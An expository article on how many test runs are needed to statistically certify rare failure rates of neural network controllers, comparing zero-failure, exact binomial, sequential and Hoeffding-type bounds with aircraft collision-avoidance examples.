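# How many test runs it takes to certify rare failures of neural controllers

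## What does it mean to certify a neural controller by running it?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. An autopilot, for example, reads speed and altitude and moves the control surfaces. In a neural controller, a trained neural network does this job. Before relying on one in an aircraft, car or robot, people will want to know how often it fails. One way to find out is to run the machine many times, in simulation or in the world, and count the failures. Certifying the controller by running it means using that count to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated chance that the limit is wrong.

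### The closed loop and the episode

A neural controller runs in a closed loop, meaning that its commands affect what it measures next. The network issues a command, the vehicle responds while wind and other traffic also affect it, and the sensors send the network new measurements. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a well-known case, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks to compress a very large lookup table of rules. Once a second, one of the networks takes in the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and returns one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. A turn changes the inputs to the next network call. Much earlier work on these networks checked single outputs, for example that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.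 Bak and Tran point out that a network can satisfy every such property and still steer into a collision, because safety depends on the whole sequence of commands and on how the aircraft responds.

An invented example, simpler than collision avoidance, is a neural network that lands a small aircraft. Each flight has one landing, which takes one second to simulate on one processor core. The landing fails if the aircraft touches down too hard or outside the marked zone of the runway, and otherwise it passes.

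An episode, or run, is one complete landing, from the moment the network takes over until the aircraft is down. The network may issue hundreds of commands in that time, each depending on what the earlier ones did, but the episode has a single result. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) hold the controller and the model of its surroundings fixed, so the trajectory is a function of the disturbances alone, s = f(**x**), where **x** is the entire sequence of gusts, sensor errors and the like. If **x** also includes the starting position, it contains everything left to chance, so one random draw of **x** determines whether the landing passes.

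*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) uses the same construction for a learned controller. One random vector holds all the random variables that determine the outcome of a closed-loop experiment, and the validation consists of 150,000 such experiments with independently drawn vectors. The construction also covers controllers that make random choices of their own. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, a study of ordinary software, Ray and Thakkar (2026) treat the random seed as one more input.

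A thousand simulated landings are therefore a thousand independent trials with the same probability of failure, however complicated the events within each landing. This holds only if the network stays frozen and each landing starts from a fresh random draw of conditions. If the network kept learning between landings, the probability of failure would change from one to the next. If the weather from one landing carried over into the next, the trials would no longer be independent. Each landing counts as one result, so a log of a million commands from a thousand landings holds a thousand results.

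### The failure probability depends on where the episodes come from

The coin's bias is the failure probability p, the chance that an episode drawn from the nominal distribution fails. The nominal distribution is the probability distribution of starts and disturbances expected in use. For the landing controller, it would specify how often strong crosswinds occur, how gusts follow one another and how far the aircraft tends to be from the ideal approach path when the network takes over.

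*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the encounter models that engineers use to test these systems. One generation of the models used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Modellers fit two Bayesian networks (graphs of variables with the probabilities that link them) to such tracks, one for how an encounter begins and one for how the aircraft's motion develops from one moment to the next. To generate an encounter, a tester samples its start from the first network and the motion that follows from the second.

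The failure probability p depends on the distribution of test conditions as well as on the controller. An earlier simulation study of the collision-avoidance networks, which used the manoeuvres that aircraft actually make and included sensor noise, estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran removed the noise and drew the starting states uniformly from the whole operating range. In batches of 1.5 million runs they found on average 17 collisions with both aircraft at the same altitude, about 1 in 90,000. When the aircraft began at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, roughly 1 in 21 million. The three figures differ because they are failure probabilities of the same networks under different conditions. Neither of Bak and Tran's rates is an operational one, because the uniform draws do not describe real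 traffic. Running more simulations also cannot establish whether a simulator and its distribution match the real system.

### Two levels of probability

The target, ε, is the largest failure probability that a claim about the controller allows. If the landing controller may fail on at most 1 landing in 100, then ε = 0.01, though a real requirement would be far stricter. The confidence error, δ, is the largest allowed chance that the test certifies a controller whose p exceeds ε; 5% is a common choice. A certificate is the statement that p is at most ε, issued by a procedure that keeps the chance of false certification at or below δ for every p above ε.

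Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, write the guarantee as

P^N(p ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

(with β in place of δ). The formula contains two probabilities. The inner one, p, concerns a future episode, such as the next landing in new weather. The outer one, P^N, concerns the N episodes in the test. A bad controller can, by luck, meet only calm days during the test, and δ limits how often this may produce a false certificate. Their method computes ε from the data as the smallest bound that the runs support, whereas in a plain pass-or-fail test ε is fixed beforehand.

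*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) tests a controller that uses the transformer, the architecture familiar from language models. It reports with 95% confidence that, on each of four small benchmark systems, the probability that the state leaves a prescribed region during the test horizon is at most 0.011. This bound means that at most 11 in 1,000 future starts, drawn from the same distribution, would end in a violation. The 95% confidence refers to the random draw of test runs. If many teams repeated the whole test with fresh starts, at most about one team in twenty would arrive at a false bound. The chance of at least one false bound grows with the number of certificates, and the paper has a set of 28. With the allowed error divided by 28, all of these bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, and each is still below 0.038.

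Setting δ = 5% means that a controller worse than the target passes the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a controller that passes has a 95% chance of being good. If a firm submits 1,000 landing controllers that are all worse than the target, about 50 may pass, and all 50 certificates will be false even though the test has met its guarantee. The share of passing controllers that are bad also depends on which controllers people submit.

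### Searching, estimating and certifying

People run controllers in simulation for different purposes, and they easily mistake the result of one for another. A search, or falsification, aims to find some disturbance under which the controller fails. The searcher may pick the most severe gusts, and a single crash is enough. Finding one helps with repairs but reveals almost nothing about p. Ray and Thakkar give the example of an airliner's terrain warning that testing shows will come too late for a certain combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby terrain. The fault is now certain, but the authority that must judge it still needs to know how often that combination occurs across the fleet. Repair does not always settle the matter, because changing a separately qualified component can mean reopening its certification, and the repaired version has its own failure rate.

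An estimate is a single best value for p. The tester draws episodes from the nominal distribution and divides failures by runs, so three failed landings in 1,000 give 0.003. That result does not establish that the controller misses a target of 0.001, because a controller with p exactly 0.001 would produce three or more failures in 1,000 landings about 8% of the time. Thirty failures in 10,000 landings give the same estimate but much stronger evidence, because the chance of at least that many failures at p = 0.001 is below one in a million.

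Only a certificate includes that uncertainty in its result. Ray and Thakkar observe that each half of the requirement is trivial by itself, since the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true rate and a point estimate has zero width. The hard part is getting an interval that is both narrow and reliable.

Suppose the landing controller completes 100 simulated landings without a failure, which takes under two minutes on one core. The estimate of p is 0/100 = 0, which is not credible, and the result does not certify that p is at most 0.01 either. A controller that fails on 1 landing in 50, twice the allowed rate, completes 100 landings without a failure with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. For a controller only just worse than the target, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A team that certified controllers after 100 such landings would pass some unacceptable ones more than one time in three,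 and its δ would be 0.37 instead of 0.05. A longer run without failures can certify the controller, and the same calculation gives the length needed.

The tester must also set the rule before the runs begin. A team that restarts its count after each crash and waits for 100 clean landings in a row will eventually get them, even from the controller that fails 1 time in 50. Ray and Thakkar point out more generally that an interval computed for a fixed number of runs loses its guarantee if the tester chooses that number by watching the results, unless the method accounts for this.

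### What is particular to neural controllers

This arithmetic applies equally to a neural network and to a controller of a few hundred lines of code, but an engineer could also read the code. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry today, projects both aircraft forward and applies if-then rules, so a specialist can trace why it advised a descent. A specialist can't trace a network's decision through its weights in the same way. Tools can prove some properties of small networks directly from the weights, but Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this, so testers have to treat them as black boxes. The difference is one of degree, since Katz and colleagues report that small changes to the TCAS rules also had effects on collision risk that were hard to predict.

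A network can behave well almost everywhere and badly in a small set of situations. Bak and Tran found collisions in the aircraft networks by working backwards from collision states, usually in less than a minute. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advisories and an intruder flying straight. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back in. In another, lasting 159 seconds, the advisory jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −π to π. They consider that jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause. Random simulation would probably have missed such cases. At an average of 0.07 collisions per batch of 1.5 million runs, more than nine batches in ten contain none. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that plain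 random testing of learned agents can miss failures entirely and so lead to the deployment of unsafe systems.

A tester can certify a controller without locating its pockets of failure, because the bound on p covers the combined probability of all failures, including those that never appeared in the test. But a controller can still pass with a pocket, however alarming the behaviour inside it, if the pocket's probability under the nominal distribution is small enough.

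Retraining is the third difficulty. It adjusts many weights at once, so a repair for one kind of crosswind may alter the landing in still air, and the old certificate does not apply to the new network. Repeated testing is a burden even without neural networks. The tuning of ACAS X, the table-based successor to TCAS, alternated between evaluation and adjustment for 15 months, and Katz and colleagues single out the burden of repeating the computational validation after each update. Repeated testing also weakens the confidence guarantee. If a team submits 20 successive versions that all miss the target, and each gets a fresh test with δ = 5%, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%.

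A mathematical proof covering every trajectory would avoid these problems, but computing exactly which states a nonlinear vehicle under neural control can reach is intractable. The method in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) instead computes a somewhat larger set that contains the reachable states at each time step, and starts the next step from that set. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) reports that the excess typically grows with every step, and that analysing many steps jointly gives a tighter set but scales poorly. Over a long horizon, the set can include crash states that the vehicle would never reach.

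Proofs do succeed on narrower problems. Bak and Tran took about 32 minutes to prove the collision-avoidance system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, provided that the networks receive inputs rounded to a grid. Sampling doesn't accumulate over-approximation error, because each run follows an actual trajectory of the model, and a longer episode only takes more computing time. However, sampling gives a weaker guarantee. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) offers both kinds of guarantee for learned controllers. Its sampled version, meant for high-dimensional systems, draws individual states instead of whole episodes and does not rule out a small set of states in which the conditions for safety fail.

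## How many failure-free runs does a target require?

A controller with failure probability p completes N independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. The zero-failure test uses only this fact. The tester fixes N, runs N episodes and certifies the controller if none fails. A controller whose p exceeds ε may pass with probability at most δ. Clean records become less likely as p grows, so the bad controller with the best chance of passing is the one barely worse than the target. The condition is therefore

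(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ

and taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)). For small ε the denominator is almost exactly ε and never less, so

N ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε

runs are always enough. For the landing controller with ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the exact count is 299 landings, against the 100 that proved too few.

| Target ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
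| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3.00 billion | about 4.61 billion | about 6.91 billion |
| any small ε | 3.0/ε | 4.6/ε | 6.9/ε |

A target a thousand times stricter needs a thousand times as many runs, while cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the count by only 2.3. Accepting lower confidence therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs much. The count doesn't depend on the size of the network, the length of an episode or the number of random gusts in it.

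The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/N after N failure-free runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it too. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has an adverse reaction, the rate of such reactions is below 1 in 500 with 95% confidence. Ray and Thakkar apply the rule to a target of 10⁻⁹ and get the same three billion runs as the table.

### Allowing some failures

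One crash ends a zero-failure test, even if the controller comfortably meets its target. A tester can instead allow up to k failures and run longer. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the two statisticians who introduced it, gives the length. It discards every value of p under which k or fewer failures in N runs would have a chance below δ, and reports the largest value that remains. That value solves

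Σ C(N, j) p^j (1 − p)^(N−j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

For k = 0 the sum is just (1 − p)^N, so the zero-failure test is a special case. Dietrich and colleagues use the same calculation, under the name binomial tail inversion, as the baseline for their own method. When p is small and N is large, the sum depends only on the expected number of failures, λ = Np:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λ^k/k!) = δ.

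At δ = 0.05 the solutions for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3.00, 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75. A tester who allows three failures with a target failure rate of one in a million therefore needs about 7.8 million runs, instead of the 3 million needed when none are allowed.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, tabulate how many test episodes a client needs to certify a trained controller from a vendor without looking inside it. For a target failure rate of 5% at 90% confidence, the client needs 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does, 132 if three do, 306 if ten do and 2,275 if a hundred do. The highest observed failure rate that still passes rises from 1.3% with one failure to 4.4% with a hundred, so a longer test can certify a controller whose failure rate is closer to the target.

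They chose the exact bound over the textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, because the textbook interval misses the true value too often when p is near 0 or 1. With no failures, the formula's standard error is zero, so its upper bound is zero after any number of runs, even ten.

In an experiment by GS and colleagues, a controller for a simulated four-legged robot failed in 4.64% of 10,000 episodes under one noise setting. This was below the 5% target, but the controller received no certificate. They tested it under nine noise settings and divided the allowed error of 10% by nine, which put the upper bound on its failure rate at 5.14%, above the target. If they had tested only that one setting, the same 464 failures would have given a bound of about 4.9%, and the controller would have passed.

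### How often does a good controller pass?

The confidence error δ limits how often bad controllers pass, but not how often good ones fail. With N = 3/ε runs, a controller whose true failure probability is a third of the target averages one failure per test, so it passes only about e⁻¹ ≈ 37% of the time. The table gives pass rates at δ = 0.05 for three test lengths.

| True failure probability | No failures allowed, N = 3.0/ε | Up to 3 allowed, N = 7.8/ε | Up to 17 allowed, N = 25.5/ε |
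|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| ε/2 | 22% | 46% | 90% |
| ε/3 | 37% | 74% | over 99% |
| ε/10 | 74% | 99% | over 99% |
| ε/30 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

To have a 90% chance of passing the zero-failure test, a controller needs a failure probability p about thirty times lower than the target ε. A controller with p = ε/3 meets the target but still fails the test nearly two times in three, so a failed test is weak evidence that a controller misses its target.

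*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems, uses power analysis to choose the number of test cases in advance. Power analysis is the standard way of sizing a test so that a good system will probably pass. The proposal assumes a true failure probability of about half the target and relies on a normal approximation. The exact calculation gives 25.5/ε runs for a 90% chance of passing, eight and a half times the zero-failure count.

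*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, and considers the case in which developers have already calibrated their systems to pass the test. The certificate remains valid after calibration if the test episodes are new, because the derivation covers every fixed controller, however it was produced. But calibration can produce a useless controller, such as a landing network that never touches down too hard because it breaks off every approach. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the controller either violates the safety limit or does not complete its task.

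### Why a cleverer rule cannot save many runs

Requiring three times as many runs as the target allows per failure may seem to be the result of using a crude test. Suppose a tester has only the pass-or-fail results of N independent episodes from the nominal distribution, and may use any rule, including a randomized one, to decide whether to issue a certificate. For the test to be valid, a controller with failure probability p just above ε must receive a certificate with probability at most δ. By continuity, the same bound holds at p = ε.

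Now compare that controller with a better one, whose failure probability is p < ε. Any particular sequence of results with k failures is more or less likely under the better controller by the factor

(p/ε)^k × ((1 − p)/(1 − ε))^(N−k).

The first fraction is below 1 and the second above 1, so the factor is largest when k = 0. No sequence is more than ((1 − p)/(1 − ε))^N times as likely under the better controller. Adding up the sequences that lead to a certificate gives, for every valid rule,

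chance that the better controller passes ≤ δ × ((1 − p)/(1 − ε))^N.

For a perfect controller, with p = 0, the limit on the probability of passing is δ/(1 − ε)^N. It reaches 1 when (1 − ε)^N = δ, which gives the zero-failure count. At δ = 0.05, a perfect controller passes at most 13.6% of the time with N = 1/ε, about a third of that count, and needs 2.3/ε runs for an even chance of passing. Checking the results as they arrive does not reduce the number of runs needed to always certify a perfect controller. A rule that always certifies it after n clean runs would also certify a controller at p = ε with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so n must be at least the zero-failure count to keep that probability within δ.

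The proof assumes that the tester learns nothing except pass or fail. Ray and Thakkar show that if a solver proves a program correct on all inputs except a region of probability w, the tester only has to sample inside that region, which multiplies the number of runs needed by w. With w = 10⁻³, a 10⁻⁹ target takes three million runs instead of three billion. Solvers cannot yet produce such a proof for most neural controllers.

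### Related limits on black-box tests

Two theorems in statistics resemble this result, and they allow the tester much more freedom. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) studies learning algorithms, which take a set of data points and return a fitted model. An algorithm is stable if dropping one training point rarely changes its next prediction by more than a set amount. To test this, the analyst can split the data into κ separate sets, train on each with and without its last point, and count the sets where the two predictions differ by more than that amount. If the algorithm passes only when the count is zero, the chance that a stable algorithm passes has the same form as the limit above, with κ in place of N.

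Kim and Barber then prove that no other black-box test that is valid without assumptions about the algorithm or the data can do better, even if the analyst resamples the data, invents new data and calls the algorithm as often as desired. The proof takes a stable algorithm and makes it unstable when the training set contains one particular data value, which the test has no chance of trying. It also changes the data distribution to give this value a small probability. The altered algorithm is unstable, but the test is unlikely to encounter the value that reveals this, so it cannot pass the original algorithm much more often than the altered one.

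Like controller testing, this setting requires a guarantee without assumptions, and it leads to the same binomial arithmetic. But Kim and Barber's analyst has a fixed supply of data from an unknown distribution. If there is only enough for one set (κ = 1), an allowed error of 5% and a tolerated instability of 10% limit the pass rate to 5.6%, however much computing the analyst does. Someone who tests a controller in simulation is limited by computing time, and can draw new episodes from a known distribution for as long as the computer runs. The theorem therefore does not prove the count for controllers, which still needs the direct argument above.

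Kim and Barber's idea of a hidden fault also applies to a tester who chooses scenarios instead of drawing them at random. Divide the possible starts and disturbances into nearly 1/ε regions, each with nominal probability just above ε, and suppose the tester certifies whenever all N runs pass. The runs visit at most N regions, so if N is below 95% of the number of regions, some particular region goes unvisited in more than 5% of tests. A controller that fails everywhere in that region and nowhere else misses the target, yet the tester certifies it more than 5% of the time. The tester therefore needs about 0.95/ε runs unless they know something about where the controller fails. Without such knowledge, choosing scenarios reduces the count by a factor of about three at most.

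Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish how well a learning algorithm performs on average over the models it might produce from how well one fitted model performs. People often confuse these two questions, but the second is easy to answer with data that the training did not use. It is also the question that applies to a frozen controller, which is a fitted model, though certifying a small failure rate ε still takes 3/ε failure-free runs.

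Luo and Barber's limit applies to claims about the training recipe. Suppose a recipe yields a perfect landing controller 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise one that always crashes. Its average failure probability is 0.001, but no number of flights with one good controller will reveal the problem. Certifying that average at δ = 0.05 takes about 3,000 separately trained controllers, each trained on fresh data and tested once, and they show that more elaborate schemes can do little better. Assuming the algorithm is stable helps only if the stability is so strong that all the fitted models perform nearly alike. A team that retrains its controller therefore has to test the new network instead of relying on a certificate for the recipe.

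### Stopping when the results look good

All the counts so far assume that the tester fixes the number of runs and the allowed failures in advance. GS and colleagues advise against committing to a large budget, such as 10,000 episodes, and suggest sampling further only while certification still looks feasible. A tester who follows this advice and uses their table of counts without correction loses the guarantee. The paper's experiments used a fixed number of episodes, so its results remain valid.

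A controller that fails on exactly 5% of episodes, the edge of their target, has a 9.9% chance of no failures in 45 episodes. If it has failed once by then, the tester continues to 77 episodes, where one failure is acceptable, and this adds 4.6 percentage points to the chance of certification. Continuing to 105 and then 132 episodes adds another 3.1 and 2.3 points. After four checks the chance of a certificate is about 20%, twice the stated 10%. A tester who keeps extending the test will eventually certify this controller, because random fluctuations will bring the failure count within the limit at some test length. *AnyRank* (2026), which deals with ranking robot policies, describes the same inflation of false positives and identifies it as the mechanism behind many forms of p-hacking, the practice of analysing data until something looks significant.

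Ending a zero-failure test early is harmless if the tester stops at the first crash, because the controller is then rejected and cannot be falsely certified.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a look after every run, and his papers still appear among the references of robot-testing work such as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). The tester picks a failure probability p₁ below ε, a guess at how good the controller is, and keeps track of the ratio

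L = (p₁/ε)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − ε))^(N−k)

after N runs with k failures. Every pass raises L slightly and every failure cuts it by the factor p₁/ε. The tester certifies the controller once L reaches 1/δ. (Wald's full test also has a lower threshold, at which the tester gives up on the controller.)

The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and cannot borrow. If p = ε, the average factor per run is ε × (p₁/ε) + (1 − ε) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε) = 1, so the game is fair. If p is larger, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ coins is at most δ. Because this bound covers all future runs, the tester may check the ratio as often as desired and stop at any time.

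The next table compares how many runs fixed-length and sequential tests need after k failures, in units of 1/ε at δ = 0.05. The fixed-length figures are valid only if the tester chose k beforehand. In a sequential test, the tester can stop at the first k whose required number of runs has been reached.

| Failures so far | Fixed length | Sequential, p₁ = ε/10 | Sequential, p₁ = ε/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
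| 0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 9.4 |

With p₁ = ε/10, a controller that never fails needs 11% more runs in Wald's test than in the zero-failure test, but testing can continue after one failure. If p₁ = 0, a single failure sets L permanently to zero, so Wald's test becomes the zero-failure test.

Sequential testing can also take fewer runs on average. For a controller whose true failure probability is ε/3, a fixed-length test with a 90% chance of passing takes about 13/ε runs. The sequential test with p₁ = ε/3 takes 10/ε runs on average and eventually certifies this controller with probability 1, although several early failures can make it much longer.

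Testing successive versions of a controller requires a different correction. A team that expects to test twenty versions can allow each a 5%/20 = 0.25% chance of a false certificate. This keeps the total chance at or below 5%, but increases each zero-failure test from 3.0/ε to 6.0/ε runs. Each version must still be tested on new episodes.

A poor guess at p₁ makes Wald's test slow. The tester can hedge by splitting the initial coin between several guesses and adding up the winnings, since a mixture of fair games is also fair. If half the coin goes on p₁ = 0 and half on p₁ = ε/3, the tester can certify the controller after 3.4/ε runs with no failures, or after 7.2/ε runs with one failure. The tester can also run such a test for every possible value of ε at once. The values not yet rejected give an upper bound on p, which the tester can update after each run.

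Statisticians call such a series of bounds a confidence sequence. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) defines it as a series in which the chance that the true value ever falls outside the current bounds is at most the allowed error. An ordinary confidence interval limits this chance only for a single sample size. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) develops confidence sequences for pass-or-fail data to certify image classifiers by running them on many noisy copies of a picture.

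Checking results continuously during testing unavoidably increases the required sample, but only by a small amount. For estimating a quantity to within ±ε, *Cer-Eval* (2025) proves that the required sample grows in proportion to (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε², and that no method can improve on this rate. The ln ln(1/ε) term comes from being able to stop at any time. Even for ε = 10⁻⁹ it is only 3.0, about the same as ln(1/δ) at δ = 0.05. Ray and Thakkar, whose tool stops as soon as its interval is narrow enough, also report that the sample grows by a small constant factor.

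The number of runs still depends heavily on the bound. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a stopping rule for testing how often a language model gives false answers. Testing stops once the observed rate plus or minus a margin lies wholly on one side of the target. The margin after n samples is √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), and the rule is valid however the tester decides when to stop. With no failures, it needs about 3.4 million runs to certify ε = 10⁻³ at δ = 0.05, while the zero-failure test needs 2,995. Most of the gap comes from the type of bound, since even a fixed-length Hoeffding bound, which is of the same type, needs 1.5 million runs, 500 times the zero-failure count. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from letting the tester choose when to stop and using a margin that holds on both sides.

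## Why do Hoeffding-type bounds ask for far more runs?

Hoeffding's bound gives a valid certificate, but at a target failure rate of 10⁻³ it takes 500 times as many runs as the zero-failure test. Many papers on learned controllers use Hoeffding's bound because its formula is short and works for any bounded measurement.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality in 1963. It concerns N independent measurements, each between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed run and 0 for a pass. Write p̂ for their average, which here is the observed failure rate. A test misleads people when p̂ falls well below the true p, and for any deviation t > 0

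P(p̂ ≤ p − t) ≤ e^(−2Nt²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2t²).

With that many runs, p̂ + t is an upper bound on p that is wrong with probability at most δ. The tester can certify the controller if p̂ + t ≤ ε. In the best case no run fails, so p̂ = 0 and t can be as large as ε. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound then requires about 1.5 × 10¹² runs for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for ε = 10⁻⁹. The zero-failure test requires 3 million and 3 billion. At one second per simulated landing, certifying to 10⁻⁶ on one core takes 35 days with the zero-failure test and about 47,000 years with Hoeffding's bound.

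The extra runs come from a step in Hoeffding's proof that allows for a variance as large as 1/4. Let X be the result of one run. For any s > 0, the chance that p̂ falls short of p by at least t is at most e^(−sNt) times the N-th power of the average of e^(s(p−X)). Hoeffding showed that this average is at most e^(s²/8) for any distribution of X between 0 and 1, and choosing s = 4t then gives e^(−2Nt²). For a normally distributed X with variance V, the average would be e^(s²V/2), which equals Hoeffding's limit when V = 1/4.

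Hoeffding's formula allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest a measurement between 0 and 1 can have, however rare the failures are. Only a fair coin has that variance. A pass-or-fail result with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), which for p = 10⁻⁶ is about 10⁻⁶, or 250,000 times smaller.

### Why one count grows as 1/ε and the other as 1/ε²

The failure rate observed over N runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true failure rate. Distinguishing a coin with p = 0.5 from one with p = 0.5 + t requires a standard error, here about √(1/(4N)), of about t, so N grows as 1/t². If p is close to a small target ε, the standard error is about √(ε/N), and reducing it to about ε takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε.

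Hoeffding's count therefore suits a tester who wants to estimate an arbitrary p to within ±ε. Certification only requires showing that p is below ε. Hoeffding's count is larger by a factor of about 1/(2ε), which grows as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.5, the zero-failure test needs 5 runs and Hoeffding's bound needs 6. With ε = 0.1, they need 29 and 150.

The exact bound also needs many runs when a controller only just meets its target. With a target of 5% and a true failure rate of 4.9%, the controller needs about 130,000 runs for an even chance of passing, because the tester has to resolve a gap of 0.1 percentage points. But if the true failure rate p stays at a fixed fraction of the target ε, the number of runs again grows as 1/ε. A controller with p = 0.9ε has an even chance of passing after about 270/ε runs.

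For pass-or-fail results, *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the exact interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. Hoeffding's method overestimates how likely the observed count is under each value of p, so it rules out fewer values.

The looser bound is still common. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) reviewed tools that estimate the probability of an event by simulating a probabilistic model many times. They attribute much of the tools' inefficiency to a bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959, which is Hoeffding's inequality for pass-or-fail results, and they recommend the exact interval instead. Other tools make the opposite mistake by using approximations like the textbook formula that GS and colleagues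 rejected.

### Bounds that use the small variance

Chernoff's bound, in its relative-entropy form, keeps the exact average of e^(s(p−X)) for a pass-or-fail result and then picks the best s. For any q below p it gives

P(p̂ ≤ q) ≤ e^(−N·D(q,p)), where D(q,p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is the relative entropy between two coins with biases q and p, and it grows as the coins become easier to tell apart. For q = 0 it equals −ln(1 − p), so the bound becomes (1 − p)^N, the exact probability of no failures in N runs. Hoeffding's inequality follows from replacing D(q,p) with 2(p − q)², which is never larger. The two are close near p = 0.5, but for q = 0 and small p, D is about p and its replacement is only 2p².

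Bernstein's bound uses the variance V explicitly. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state a version, derived from a closely related inequality of George Bennett's, in which with probability at least 1 − δ

p − p̂ ≤ √(2V ln(1/δ)/N) + ln(1/δ)/(3N).

For large N the first term dominates, and the slack is about 2√V times Hoeffding's. If a controller fails with probability ε, the variance of its pass/fail outcome is just below ε. With p = V = ε, p̂ = 0 and δ = 0.05, solving for N gives about 7.9/ε runs.

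For measurements that are not pass or fail, the mean does not determine the variance, and testers rarely know it. Maurer and Pontil therefore replace V with the sample variance V̂, which the tester computes from the runs. Their empirical Bernstein bound is

p − p̂ ≤ √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)).

If no run fails, the sample variance V̂ and the first term are both zero. The tester then needs 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)) ≤ ε. At δ = 0.05, ln 40 ≈ 3.69, so N is about 8.6/ε, or 2.9 times the 3.0/ε of the exact binomial bound. The second term has to be this large because a controller with a small failure rate will often pass every run, which makes V̂ zero.

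Part of the excess comes from the ln(2/δ) term, which appears because Maurer and Pontil give half of δ to errors in the mean and half to errors in the variance. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that this split makes the interval 11% longer for large samples at δ = 0.05, and derives a sharper version. In the zero-failure case, the split raises the number of runs by 23%.

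The next table gives the number of runs needed to certify ε = 10⁻⁶ at δ = 0.05, with the allowed number of failures fixed in advance.

| Bound | No failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 3.0 million | 7.8 million |
| Chernoff, relative entropy | 3.0 million | 9.4 million |
| Bernstein, with V = ε | 7.9 million | 12.7 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.6 million | 16.3 million |
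| Hoeffding | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

The first four counts all grow as 1/ε, so choosing among them changes the number of runs by a factor of about three at most. Hoeffding's count is far larger, at 1.5 trillion runs, and three failures add only about six million to it.

### Hoeffding certificates for learned controllers

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) describes a procedure that later papers have followed. Model predictive control chooses each command by solving an optimization problem over the next stretch of time. This can be too slow for fast machines, so the procedure trains a neural network to approximate the solution, then runs the network in closed loop from random starting states. A trajectory counts as a success if it meets a condition that implies stability and constraint satisfaction. Hoeffding's inequality turns the observed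 success rate into a lower bound on the true one.

If the bound falls short, the procedure adds trajectories and checks again, up to a maximum. If every check uses the same δ, without correcting for repeated testing, the chance of a false certificate rises, although Hoeffding's bound is loose enough when failures are rare to absorb much of the extra error. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) applies the same kind of validation to a power tool with a control step of one millisecond. A trajectory succeeds if the network's largest normalized error stays below a threshold at every step.

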